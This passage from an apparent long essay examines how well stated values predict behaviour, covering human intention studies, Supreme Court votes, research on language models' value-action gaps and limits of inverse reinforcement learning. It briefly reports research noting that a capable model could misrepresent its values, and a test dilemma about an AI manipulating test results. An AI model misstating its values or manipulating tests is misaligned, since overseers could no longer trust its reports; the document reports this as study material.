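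Exercise is one of the best-studied cases. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 109 samples with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and doing it. This is well above the correlations for general moral values, though the comparison isn't exact because the behaviours differ. *The Best Laid Plans* reports that intentions account for 20% to 40% of the variation across a range of behaviours, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.63.

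A correlation between intention and behavior doesn't show whether "yes" and "no" are equally reliable. Suppose 60 out of 100 people intend to exercise and 32 of them do, while 5 of the other 40 exercise anyway. The correlation is 0.41, the same as in the meta-analysis, but a "no" is right 88% of the time and a "yes" only 53%. These numbers are invented, but exercise takes effort and few people do it by accident, so a pattern like this is plausible. If Mara says she has no intention of funding the campaign, the predictor could reasonably give that more weight than a promise to fund it.

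Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, argue that strong intentions predict behaviour better than weak ones, and are also more stable over time and harder to change. The predictor can ask Mara how certain she is and how important the decision is to her, then ask again a few weeks later. If her answer changes without her learning anything new, her stated intention deserves less weight. Yang and colleagues also found that planning when to act and how to deal with obstacles helps to explain how intentions lead to exercise, so it is worth asking whether Mara has begun the paperwork.

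Mara's intention should predict what she does better than most people's intention to exercise predicts whether they exercise, because she only needs to sign one form at a scheduled meeting, while they have to find the time and energy repeatedly. This is a reason to start above the 0.41, but it doesn't show how far above.

### Predicting Supreme Court votes

Much stronger predictions are possible in some settings. Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover (1989) scored how liberal or conservative each US Supreme Court nominee appeared in newspaper editorials published before Senate confirmation. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the justices later voted for the liberal side in civil liberties cases.

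Segal and other colleagues extended the analysis in 1995. The scores of justices appointed by presidents from Eisenhower to George H. W. Bush correlated strongly with their votes in economic as well as civil liberties cases. The results were weaker for justices appointed by Roosevelt and Truman.

These scores measure the values that journalists attributed to the nominees. The journalists could draw on a nominee's earlier rulings, speeches and political career, so predictions based on the scores rest partly on past behaviour. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a nominee's own description of their values would have predicted their behaviour. It suggests that a predictor should ask both Mara and her colleagues what she cares about.

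The setting also makes prediction easier. The scores describe liberal and conservative positions on legal questions, which is close to what the votes are about. Justices serve for life, so they don't have to please voters or an employer, and a justice who favours one side can act on that preference just by voting. But the professors were also quite free to choose whether to answer their emails, so freedom from constraints isn't enough by itself to make stated values predict behaviour.

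### Predicting many actions and predicting one

The Supreme Court correlation has another advantage over most of the others, which is that it concerns each justice's votes across many cases. A long record averages out the peculiarities of individual decisions. Suppose that, across grant officers, concern for animals has a correlation of r with the choice in any single decision, and that any two decisions by the same officer have a correlation of c with each other. The correlation between the concern and the officer's total over n decisions is then

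r√n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)c)

The numerator grows because each decision reflects the same concern. The denominator grows more slowly if c is small, because the other influences on the decisions partly cancel out. If r and c are both 0.2, the correlation rises from 0.20 for one decision to 0.33 for five and 0.41 for twenty. It cannot exceed 0.2 ÷ √0.2, or about 0.45, however many decisions the predictor adds.

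This improves forecasts of Mara's total over the year, but not of her choice at the next meeting. Even a perfect forecast of the total would leave the single choice uncertain. If a predictor knew that a justice would vote for the liberal side in exactly 70% of cases, but knew nothing about the next case, a prediction of a liberal vote would still have a 30% chance of being wrong. Someone who reads that values predict votes with a correlation of 0.80 could easily expect too much accuracy in a single case.

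Adding actions together won't make a statement predict them if it has little to do with them. The Dutch panel members reported how many of the previous 28 days they had eaten chicken, which is already a total, and their general moral scores still didn't predict it. The actions also need to be similar. Mara's grants over twenty meetings form a useful total because she chooses between the same kinds of projects each time. A total that mixed grants with blood donation and emails would be less useful because those behaviours have very different causes.

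### What this means for Mara's precision

If the predictor has no record of Mara's choices, it can use this evidence to choose her precision roughly. Suppose that half of grant officers would fund the campaign, and that a gap of 5 between her evaluations is comparable to a score one standard deviation above average. A correlation of 0.2, typical of the better results for general values, then gives a probability of 0.58 and a precision of about 0.07. A correlation of 0.4, close to the figure for intentions to exercise, gives 0.67 and a precision of 0.14. The precision of 0.5 used for the forecast of 0.92 would require a correlation slightly above 0.8, as high as the correlation for Supreme Court justices' votes over many cases.

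Mara's imaginary record of 20 choices gave a precision of 0.28 and a probability of 0.80. This would correspond to a correlation of about 0.64, slightly above the usual range for intentions. A probability that high is believable for someone who has rated the actual grants and can carry out her choice by signing a form, but it is too optimistic for a forecast based only on what Mara says. If the predictor has only her general statement that animals may count, a probability between 0.55 and 0.65 would be easier to defend.

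## How well stated values predict what language models do

People's general values predict their behaviour poorly, but researchers usually had only a few answers from each person and often had to rely on people's own accounts of what they did. Researchers can test language models more thoroughly, because they can ask a model what it values, give it thousands of choices and record every one. In most such tests, a model's stated values predict its choices only weakly, though part of the gap between the two comes from how researchers ask.

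### A cleaner test of weaker statements

Filling in a questionnaire can affect what a person does later, but researchers can ask a language model about its values in one session and test its choices in another, with no memory carried over. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) uses separate sessions because a model that has just stated a principle often sticks to it for the rest of the session. Researchers can also remove most of the randomness from a model's answers and change one detail of a scenario at a time, such as the gender of a name.

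The lack of memory also makes a model's statements weaker evidence. When Mara describes her values, she can draw on her memory of past decisions, but a model in a fresh session has none to remember. Its developers have also trained it to give acceptable answers to questions about values, and that training may affect its answers more than its choices. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, add that a capable model could selectively misrepresent its values, which is one reason they prefer to study choices.

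A model's statements also depend more on wording than its choices do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and a set of practical choices, each in five wordings. Rewording the questionnaire typically changed a model's scores by 9.3% of their average, while rewording the choices changed how often it picked each value by 2.5%.

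### Choosing between described actions

Chiu and colleagues designed LitmusValues, a test that covers 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and care. They took these from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave. To find the stated values of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they asked each model 1,200 questions about which of two values mattered more. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has been manipulating test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

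Another model identified the values behind each action. Choosing an action counts as a win for the values behind it and a loss for the values behind the alternative. These wins and losses determine each value's rating, much as match results determine a chess player's.

Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and 1st in their choices. The rank correlation between the two orderings, which would be 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 is hard to distinguish from no relationship. The models therefore didn't clearly act against their stated values, but knowing those values wouldn't have helped predict their choices.

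One likely reason is that a word like "privacy" can refer to too many things. When Chiu and colleagues separated effects on humans from effects on other AI systems, privacy ranked an average of 5.9 places higher for humans across ten models. If a question doesn't specify whose privacy is at stake, the answer depends on how the model interprets it. The Dutch surveys had a similar problem, since questions about care in general were worse predictors of what people ate than questions about animals.

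Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, made the questions more specific. Their framework, ValueActionLens, combines 56 values with 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health and politics. A language model wrote 14,784 actions, two for each of the 7,392 combinations, with one expressing the value and the other going against it. Shen and colleagues told seven models to suppose they came from the given country, then asked whether they agreed with the value and which of the two actions they would choose.

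The models' actions contradicted their statements in 14% to 19% of cases. This low rate doesn't show that the statements helped predict the actions, because the models agreed with most of the values and usually chose the actions that expressed them. The published figures for GPT-4o-mini imply that always predicting the action that expressed the value, regardless of the model's statements, would have been right about 84% of the time, almost exactly as often as predicting from the statements. For GPT-3.5-turbo, ignoring the statements in this way would have been right about 97% of the time, compared with 81% for using them.

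Shen and colleagues therefore report F1 scores, which here measure how well a model's stated disagreement with a value identifies the cases where it acts against that value. The maximum is 1, and they estimate that random guessing would score about 0.3. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.18.

The wording of the second question may explain some of the mismatches. It asks which action is more aligned with "your value on 'Social Power'". A model that rejects social power could reasonably take this to mean "which action displays social power?" and choose that one. In 97% of GPT-3.5-turbo's mismatches, the model disagreed with a value and then picked the action that expressed it. But in most of Claude Sonnet 4's mismatches, the model agreed with a value and then picked the action that didn't express it, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

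Huang and colleagues compared models with people. Their dataset, ValAct-15K, uses 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects such as work, money and relationships. Each request has five questions, and each question offers four actions that express different values. Ten models answered these questions and filled in a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. Fifty-five people did a shorter version, and the researchers used answers from the 47 who passed enough attention checks.

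The correlation between an agent's questionnaire scores and how often it chose each value was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference is too small to show that people are more consistent. These figures measure whether an agent more often chooses the values it rates higher, so they don't fit the formula in the previous section, which needs a correlation across agents.

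The ten models chose so similarly that a predictor could have ignored their stated values. For every pair of models, the correlation between how often they chose each value was at least 0.99, so a model's choices were far easier to predict from another company's model than from its own questionnaire answers. The people's average choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average, which suggests that some actions were better advice than others. If the actions that expressed power were usually bad advice, a model would rarely pick them, however highly it rated power.

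### When the test creates the gap

Some apparent gaps between models' stated values and their choices are not inconsistencies. Gu and colleagues compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in related scenarios. The share of answers favouring a principle differed between the two by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But one general question asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and a scenario used to test it involves a car that can avoid five pedestrians only by hitting two other people. Someone could consistently accept the first sacrifice and reject the second.

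Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes. The model must then choose "she" or "he" for a nurse or an engineer, with no neutral option. A stereotyped pattern across many occupations would be good evidence of a gap between the model's stated values and its choices, but a single answer could be arbitrary.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much forced choices matter by running three versions of LitmusValues on 24 models. Some versions let models answer "equal" or "it depends" instead of picking a side.

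| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between stated values and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick a side | Must pick a side | Varies widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Must pick a side | Much higher overall; from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When a model could give a neutral answer about its values, it did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues excluded these answers when they ranked the values, so the ranking reflected only comparisons where the model had a clear preference.

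An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose privacy and creativity each appear in 150 questions, and a model has a clear preference in 50 of the questions about each value. It favours privacy in 40 of those 50, but creativity in only 20. In the other 100 questions about each value it has no preference, so if it has to answer, its choice depends on quirks of wording. It happens to choose privacy in 30 of the 100 questions about privacy, and creativity in 65 of the 100 about creativity.

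If the model must always pick a side, creativity wins 85 questions and privacy wins 70, so creativity ranks higher. If it can answer "it depends", only clear preferences count, and privacy ranks higher because it wins 80% of its remaining questions, while creativity wins 40% of its own. The second ranking is more likely to match the model's choices in the dilemmas, because forced answers can reflect quirks in the wording of the abstract questions, and there is no reason to expect those quirks to recur in the dilemmas.

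Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas has the opposite effect because it removes choices that the ranking is supposed to predict. If a model answers neutrally in 95% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 choices are left to rank 16 values, and a few unusual dilemmas can determine the order. Some small models answered neutrally in nearly every dilemma.

A correlation near zero in this version doesn't show that the model's statements were misleading. A model that answers "it depends" both in general and in a particular dilemma is consistent, but the calculation discards both answers. As in the kidney experiment, a predictor should treat declining to choose as a possible action. If a model often answers "it depends" when asked about its values, the predictor has some reason to expect it to decline to choose in a dilemma.

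The original LitmusValues result, which came entirely from forced choices, therefore probably overstates the gap. But the improved correlation applies only where the model has a clear preference. Since at least 48% of the answers about values were neutral, a predictor would often have no stated preference to use.

### Whether reasoning closes the gap

If a model loses track of its values when it answers quickly, reasoning first should help it follow them. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* with requests for advice. For each request, a model marked ten values as ones to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally in the advice. Separately, it wrote advice directly and again after four steps of reasoning. A judging model then identified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

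The table gives the agreement between the marked values and the advice for 500 requests. Perfect agreement would score 1 and random labels about 0.3.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning lowered agreement in three of the four models, which lost 23% to 31% of their advantage over random labels. It raised agreement in Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four, so the decline may not apply to later models. Values such as power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training for socially acceptable answers may filter these values out. Correcting the finished advice improved agreement more than correcting the reasoning.

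The scores probably understate how well the advice matched the marked values. A value that the advice never mentions counts as neutral, so a model that marks six values to encourage and then writes three sentences will seem to abandon some of them. The judging model also made mistakes. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But neither problem obviously explains why reasoning lowered the scores.

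Chiu and colleagues gave o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 more room to reason about the LitmusValues dilemmas, and the value priorities in the models' choices barely changed. Long reasoning therefore doesn't justify giving a model's stated values more weight.

### From recommended actions to actions taken

The models in these tests picked a described action or wrote advice, and nothing happened as a result. Such choices can still carry some information about other behaviour. Chiu and colleagues compared the priorities in 28 models' dilemma choices with the models' published scores on HarmBench, a test of how models respond to harmful requests. Models that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer (a rank correlation of 0.51), and models that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). But only six of the 16 values had a significant correlation, and many of the models came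 from the same few families, so these links are less certain than they would be with 28 unrelated models.

In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents that have to find out what is going on, take a series of steps and deal with the results. They built 394 simulated software environments and 4,335 tasks. Each task puts two values in conflict, but its instructions don't point out the conflict. Psychologists checked every task, and a judging model scored how far the agent's whole series of actions followed each value.

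Four of the models also answered multiple-choice questions about the same conflicts, and the priorities in their answers differed strikingly from those in their actions. Even a hypothetical choice about the same conflict can therefore mislead a predictor. Dong and colleagues didn't ask the models for general statements about their values, so the comparison doesn't show how well such statements would have predicted their actions.

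How highly models rank privacy also depends on the test. In the LitmusValues dilemmas, the leading models all ranked it first or second out of 16. In the Agent-ValueBench tasks based on a questionnaire about life values, every model ranked it 12th or lower out of 14. The comparison is loose, because a questionnaire about people's lives may treat privacy as time to oneself, while LitmusValues is more concerned with protecting people's data. Still, someone who knew only that a model "puts privacy first" would have been badly wrong about its actions in the Agent-ValueBench tasks.

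The same model can also act on different priorities in different harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out the actions it picks. Moving Claude Sonnet 4.6 from a basic harness to OpenClaw raised conformity from 7th place to 2nd among its values. The effects depend on the model. In the Codex harness, the score for closed-mindedness fell from 5.96 to 3.29 for GPT-5.4 but rose from 4.18 to 7.67 for Kimi K2.5, so a predictor can't apply the same correction to every model in a given harness.

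Dong and colleagues consider these shifts as large as the differences between model families. That comparison is unfair because it compares shifts in single values with differences in averages of several values, which vary less. The score for authority alone ranged from 2.09 to 7.80 across models in the basic harness. A predictor needs to know both the model and the harness, but these results don't show that the harness matters as much as the model.

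### Values supplied in instructions

A predictor often knows which values an AI system's instructions tell it to follow, and these may be more useful than the model's account of its own values. In multiple-choice tests, models follow a single instructed value well. When Huang and colleagues told four models to choose the action that best fitted a named value, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as someone who strongly held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average drop was the largest, at 3.9 percentage points.

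Models follow long lists of values much less reliably. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of the 16 LitmusValues values and told it always to favour the higher-ranked value. This brought the choices of a few models closer to their rankings but moved those of many others, including the Claude models, further away. The instruction may have been stricter than the models' own answers, since a model that had often answered "it depends" now had to follow a fixed order. In earlier work by Liu and colleagues, a similar method improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

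Where the instructions appear also affects how well agents follow them. Dong and colleagues told three agents to follow a ranking of five moral values that differed as much as possible from their usual one. When the ranking was in the prompt, an average of 1.3 values ended up in the right place, barely more than the 1 expected from a random ranking. Putting it in a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness, raised the average to 3.7. That figure uses whichever harness worked best for each agent, so a harness picked in advance would probably produce a smaller improvement.

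An agent's surroundings can override even a value it usually follows. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave web agents values or preferences to follow on copies of shopping, travel, dining and housing sites. The agents consistently shifted towards results that fitted these values and used the relevant search filters more. But discounts and advertisements frequently overrode the values, and the agents then rationalised their choices instead of reasoning from the values.

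### Wrong beliefs, wrong preferences or a failure to act on them

An agent that makes a bad move may have misjudged its situation, preferred the wrong outcome, or failed to act on its beliefs and preferences. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these possibilities in a simple game. The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a 9 × 9 grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole grid as text and chose one of four directions.

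Okcu and colleagues trained classifiers to read the model's beliefs, such as its position and whether it had the key, from its internal activity. They inferred its values from its moves instead of asking it to state them. For this they used a logit model with a precision of 1, in which the probability of a move depended on the value of the situation it led to.

If the model acted on stable values, the values inferred from some of its moves should predict the rest. They predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before the model reasoned and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. The low figures could mean that the model acted inconsistently or that the method captured its values badly. The method did substantially better with the moves of a perfect player, so it can find consistent values where they exist.

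Okcu and colleagues also measured how much value the model lost through its choices, and split the loss into two parts. Take Jill, the physician with three drugs. If she knew which drug was the cure, she could achieve 100. Given her uncertainty, her best choice is drug A, which achieves 90, so she loses 10. If she prescribed drug B, which has an average value of 0, she would lose 100, of which 10 would come from uncertainty and 90 from not choosing the best drug given her beliefs. They call this second part the belief-action gap.

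The average belief-action gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, so reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs and values. This doesn't contradict the results for advice, which compared behaviour with stated values. But the loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314, which is odd because the model could see the whole grid. The classifiers may be responsible, since their accuracy in identifying the model's exact position in new situations fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% afterwards.

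The model's reports about the grid were not enough to predict its moves. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way. Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. Of 682 changes in that preference, only 14 coincided with one of its reports about the grid becoming correct or incorrect.

Interrupting the reasoning to ask for a move worked better. The move that the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Someone who can interrupt an agent this way could forecast its action well, as long as nothing new enters the reasoning. Adding one sentence that called the second-choice move correct always changed the model's choice when the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7, and still changed it in 62.5% of cases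 when that probability was at least 0.95. These results come from one fairly small model in one game, so the percentages may be very different elsewhere.

### Forecasting a newer model

A predictor should choose evidence that matches both the information available about the model and the behaviour in question.

| Source | Where the values came from | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues; Mahajan and colleagues | Its answers about pairs of values | Chose between described actions |
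| Gu and colleagues | Its answers to general questions | Chose between described options |
| Shen and colleagues | Its answers as someone from a given country | Chose between described actions |
| Huang and colleagues | A values questionnaire | Chose between described actions |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Its answers about each request for advice | Wrote advice |
| Dong and colleagues | Its multiple-choice decisions | Acted in simulated software |
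| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Its instructions | Acted on copies of websites |
| Okcu and colleagues | Its other moves | Moved through a game |

The tests of actions taken didn't compare those actions with the model's own statements about its values. Anyone predicting a model's actions from such statements alone must therefore extrapolate from tests of recommended actions. The differences between multiple-choice and agent behaviour are a reason for caution.

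Most of the models are also old. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have had several successors, and their rankings and correlations may not apply to current models. Mahajan and colleagues found that more capable models tended to have a stronger link between stated values and choices (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but only when the questions allowed neutral answers and the dilemmas did not. When both forced a choice, there was no clear relationship. Older results are more useful as a guide to testing. Forced answers hide indifference in any model that has it, and a high rate of agreement means little if always guessing the same answer does just as well.

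If the agent is a language model, the predictor may be able to test the decision directly. If Mara's foundation handed her choice to an AI system, the predictor could run the same model 50 times with the same harness, instructions and applications. If the model funded the campaign in 41 of those runs, a forecast of about 0.82 would be reasonable, regardless of what the model had said about animals. The test has to match the real setting closely, because even a "most popular" badge on the health programme's application could change the result.

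## Why the inference fails and how each failure shows

Predicting an agent's action from its values requires an account of how the agent gets from one to the other. If that account is wrong, the forecast can fail even when the agent has described its values perfectly. A predictor who can run a model 50 times avoids this problem because they don't need to know its values.

### Values and procedures

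Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the opposite problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. The planner, p, is the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour, with all its mistakes and biases. Together they produce the agent's policy, π, which specifies what it does in every situation:

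p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy. So even someone who knew what Mara would do in every possible situation couldn't rule out any set of values from that alone. If she funds the health programme, every set of values is consistent with that choice, given a suitable planner.

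| What Mara wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The health programme | She picks what she wants most |
| The campaign | She picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She renews last year's grant, which went to health |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A program for an agent that wants nothing and follows π regardless is hardly longer than a program for π itself. The same is true for an agent that wants only to do what π specifies. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also adds almost no code, and the resulting agent, which wants the opposite and always picks the option it wants least, behaves in exactly the same way.

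They also argue that any explanation people would find sensible is far more complicated than these, because it has to describe every human bias in detail. For example, it must specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is the weakest step in the argument, and they present it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated explanation might still be the shortest way to produce it. Similar reasoning would imply that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions of the universe, since "everything happens exactly as it did" would count as a short law. But these objections don't rule out the reversed explanation, because "pick the best" and "pick the worst" are about equally short instructions.

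### What this means for a forecast

The result is less damaging to prediction than to the study of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, and such an observer can predict everything the agent does. A predictor can also use either of two sets of preferences that no data could distinguish, which *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, calls "prediction-identical".

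Knowing an agent's values isn't enough to predict its actions, because the same values can lead to different actions depending on how the agent chooses. Mara funds the campaign if she picks the grant with the higher average, but the health programme if she follows her most credible view or renews last year's grant. Her values don't support any forecast without an assumption about how she chooses, and the forecast of 0.92 assumed that she averages and then chooses with a precision of 0.5.

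Explanations that fit all of an agent's past choices can also predict different actions once circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the same behaviour generally fits many combinations of rewards and beliefs. Suppose Mara keeps turning down a campaign. She might value a success at 100 and think it has a 0.2 chance of succeeding, or value a success at 40 and think the chance is 0.5. With a credence of 0.3 that animals count, the campaign scores 6 either way. If a convincing study then raises her estimate of the chance to 0.8, the campaign scores 24 in the first case and 9.6 in the second, so she would prefer it to the health programme only in the first case.

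Rawat and Rust describe two ways to separate rewards from beliefs. One is to study choices where the reward is obvious. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game, so researchers could use the direction of their serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances. The other is to watch the same agent in two environments where its actions have sufficiently different consequences.

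People already do something similar when they interpret each other. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think he probably doesn't have those cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident play that he does. Someone who saw how she played when she knew Bob's cards could tell which explanation was right, but only by assuming that she plays sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because observation alone can't establish them.

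*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between values and behaviour from tasks in which the rewards are known. The predictor could show Mara twenty pairs of projects and ask her to choose the one in each pair that would treat more patients. It could then learn something about how she chooses from her mistakes, whatever she thinks about animals. Measuring the link is worthwhile because very mild errors in the assumed link can cause very large errors in the inferred preferences, as Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

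### Insincere statements

An agent may choose what to say for its effect on the listener. If the chair of Mara's board keeps rescue hens, Mara may speak warmly about animals whatever she thinks of them. The usual sign is that her answers shift towards what each listener would like to hear. The predictor can check for this by comparing what she tells the chair with what she tells a friend outside the foundation.

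Asking Mara whether she meant it is much less useful. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on how people attribute values to each other, points out that the statements we use to identify lies may be misleading too. If she controls a small budget of her own, a better test is to ask her to commit part of it to an animal project today, because that makes insincerity expensive.

A predictor who needs a group's base rate can use a coin toss to protect people who give an embarrassing answer. Suppose 100 grant officers are asked whether they privately think animals don't matter. Each tosses a coin in secret, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60 say "yes", about 50 of them probably did so because their coin landed heads. The other 10 or so came from the roughly 50 officers who answered truthfully, so about 20% of officers hold the view, though nobody can tell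 which ones.

### Statements too general for the case

Like "humans first", the statement "human welfare matters most" is compatible with funding either grant. A quick check is to imagine Mara making each choice and ask whether she could give the statement as her reason. If she could in both cases, the statement doesn't help predict which grant she will fund.

The predictor can test whether the statement is too vague to use by showing it to ten people who don't know Mara and asking which grant its author would fund. If they split five to five, it is too vague. If nine choose the health programme, the statement has a clear ordinary meaning, though Mara may still have meant something else. The predictor can check by asking her about campaigns for farm animals, as the Dutch survey results on diet also suggest.

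### Different options or constraints

Mara may be choosing from different options than the predictor assumes. The foundation's charter might forbid political campaigning, or another funder might have offered to pay for the campaign if she doesn't. In either case she could fund the health programme while valuing the campaign exactly as she said. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on this error, which they call choice set misspecification.

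An agent may not have considered an option if she rates it highly but passes over it without seeming to find the decision difficult or regret it. The predictor should ask her to list the options she considered before asking why she chose one. Starting with "Why didn't you fund the campaign?" tells her that it was an option, and she may invent a reason for rejecting it.

Even if the predictor knows the options, the agent may expect different results from them than the predictor does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this can make prediction fail even under very favourable conditions. The paper assumes that an AI system always maximises a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where it learned. In the paper's example, the system chooses between two treatments, and in the original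 data treatment 1 works for 40% of patients and treatment 2 for 60%. The system then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

Bellot and colleagues give two models of the illness that fit the original data equally well. If the system has learned one of them, it expects treatment 1 to work for 20% of the new patients and treatment 2 for 80%, so it chooses treatment 2. If it has learned the other, it expects treatment 1 to work for 80% and treatment 2 for 40%, so it chooses treatment 1. Its past behaviour can't show which model it has learned.

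They also prove that if the system knows only that something has changed, not how, an observer can't rule out any decision. Observing the system in more environments narrows the possibilities. When forecasts work in familiar settings but fail in new ones, the predictor should therefore consider the agent's beliefs as the cause before its values, and ask what the agent expects each option to do in the new setting.

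### Unstated motives

People usually mention only some of their motives. Suppose Mara dislikes the campaign's director, and avoiding him is worth 8 to her on the same scale as her other values. Her evaluation of the campaign then falls from 15 to 7, and the probability that she funds it falls from 0.92 to 0.18. She may have hidden this motive, forgotten it or never noticed it.

An unstated motive keeps pushing choices in the same direction, while random mistakes push them in both. If Mara turns down every project this director proposes, including ones she rates highly, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The predictor can test for the motive by changing only the detail it depends on, for example by describing the same campaign under another director. This is usually easier than getting her to admit that she dislikes the director.

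The predictor doesn't have to decide whether the influence is a real value or a bias. *Normative assumptions* compares people who offer less for a product after hearing a low but irrelevant number with hypothetical people who offer less after the seller insults them. It treats the first reaction as a bias and the second as closer to a reasonable preference, especially if the insult is public. To forecast the offer, the predictor needs to know only whether the number or the insult will be present when the person decides.

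### Habit and weakness of will

In a habitual choice, the situation triggers the action and the agent never compares the options. If Mara renews health grants automatically, doubling the campaign's benefits won't change what she does. This insensitivity to the stakes is the main sign of habit. Following the most credible view can also cause it, but that takes thought and so is slower than habit. The predictor can interrupt the routine, for example by giving Mara a form that doesn't show last year's grants, and check whether her choices begin to follow her evaluations.

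Weakness of will, or akrasia, means acting against one's own judgement about what to do. It can come from giving too much weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose Mara values the campaign 5 points more than the health programme, and would feel that extra satisfaction a week after the meeting. Funding the campaign means an argument with the chair at the meeting, which she dislikes by 4 points. She discounts anything in the future by dividing its value by 1 plus the number of weeks until it happens. Four weeks before the meeting, the satisfaction counts for 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 and her dislike of the argument for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, so she sincerely intends to fund the campaign. On the day, the satisfaction counts for 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 and her dislike of the argument for the full 4, so she backs out.

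A reversal like this just before the decision is one sign of weakness of will, and regret is another. *Normative assumptions* distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting the decision, as in "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it!" Only regret about the decision suggests that she acted against her judgement. The predictor can also test for it by offering her a way to commit herself a month ahead, perhaps by sending the chair a signed recommendation. If she accepts, she probably expects her resolve to fail and wants to prevent it.

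### Values that change

Mara may change her mind between stating her values and acting. Suppose 2% of grant officers on each side of the question about animals switch sides each month. After a year, the probability that an officer is on the side where she started is (1 + 0.96¹²) ÷ 2, or about 0.81. If switching sides would change Mara's probability of taking the predicted action from 0.92 to 0.08, a forecast based on last year's statement should fall from 0.92 to about 0.76.

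Someone who has really changed her mind defends her new position and no longer agrees with the old one, whereas someone who gave in to temptation still agrees with it. The obvious test is to repeat the original questions shortly before the decision. The wording should stay the same, because someone who hasn't changed her mind could answer a new questionnaire differently.

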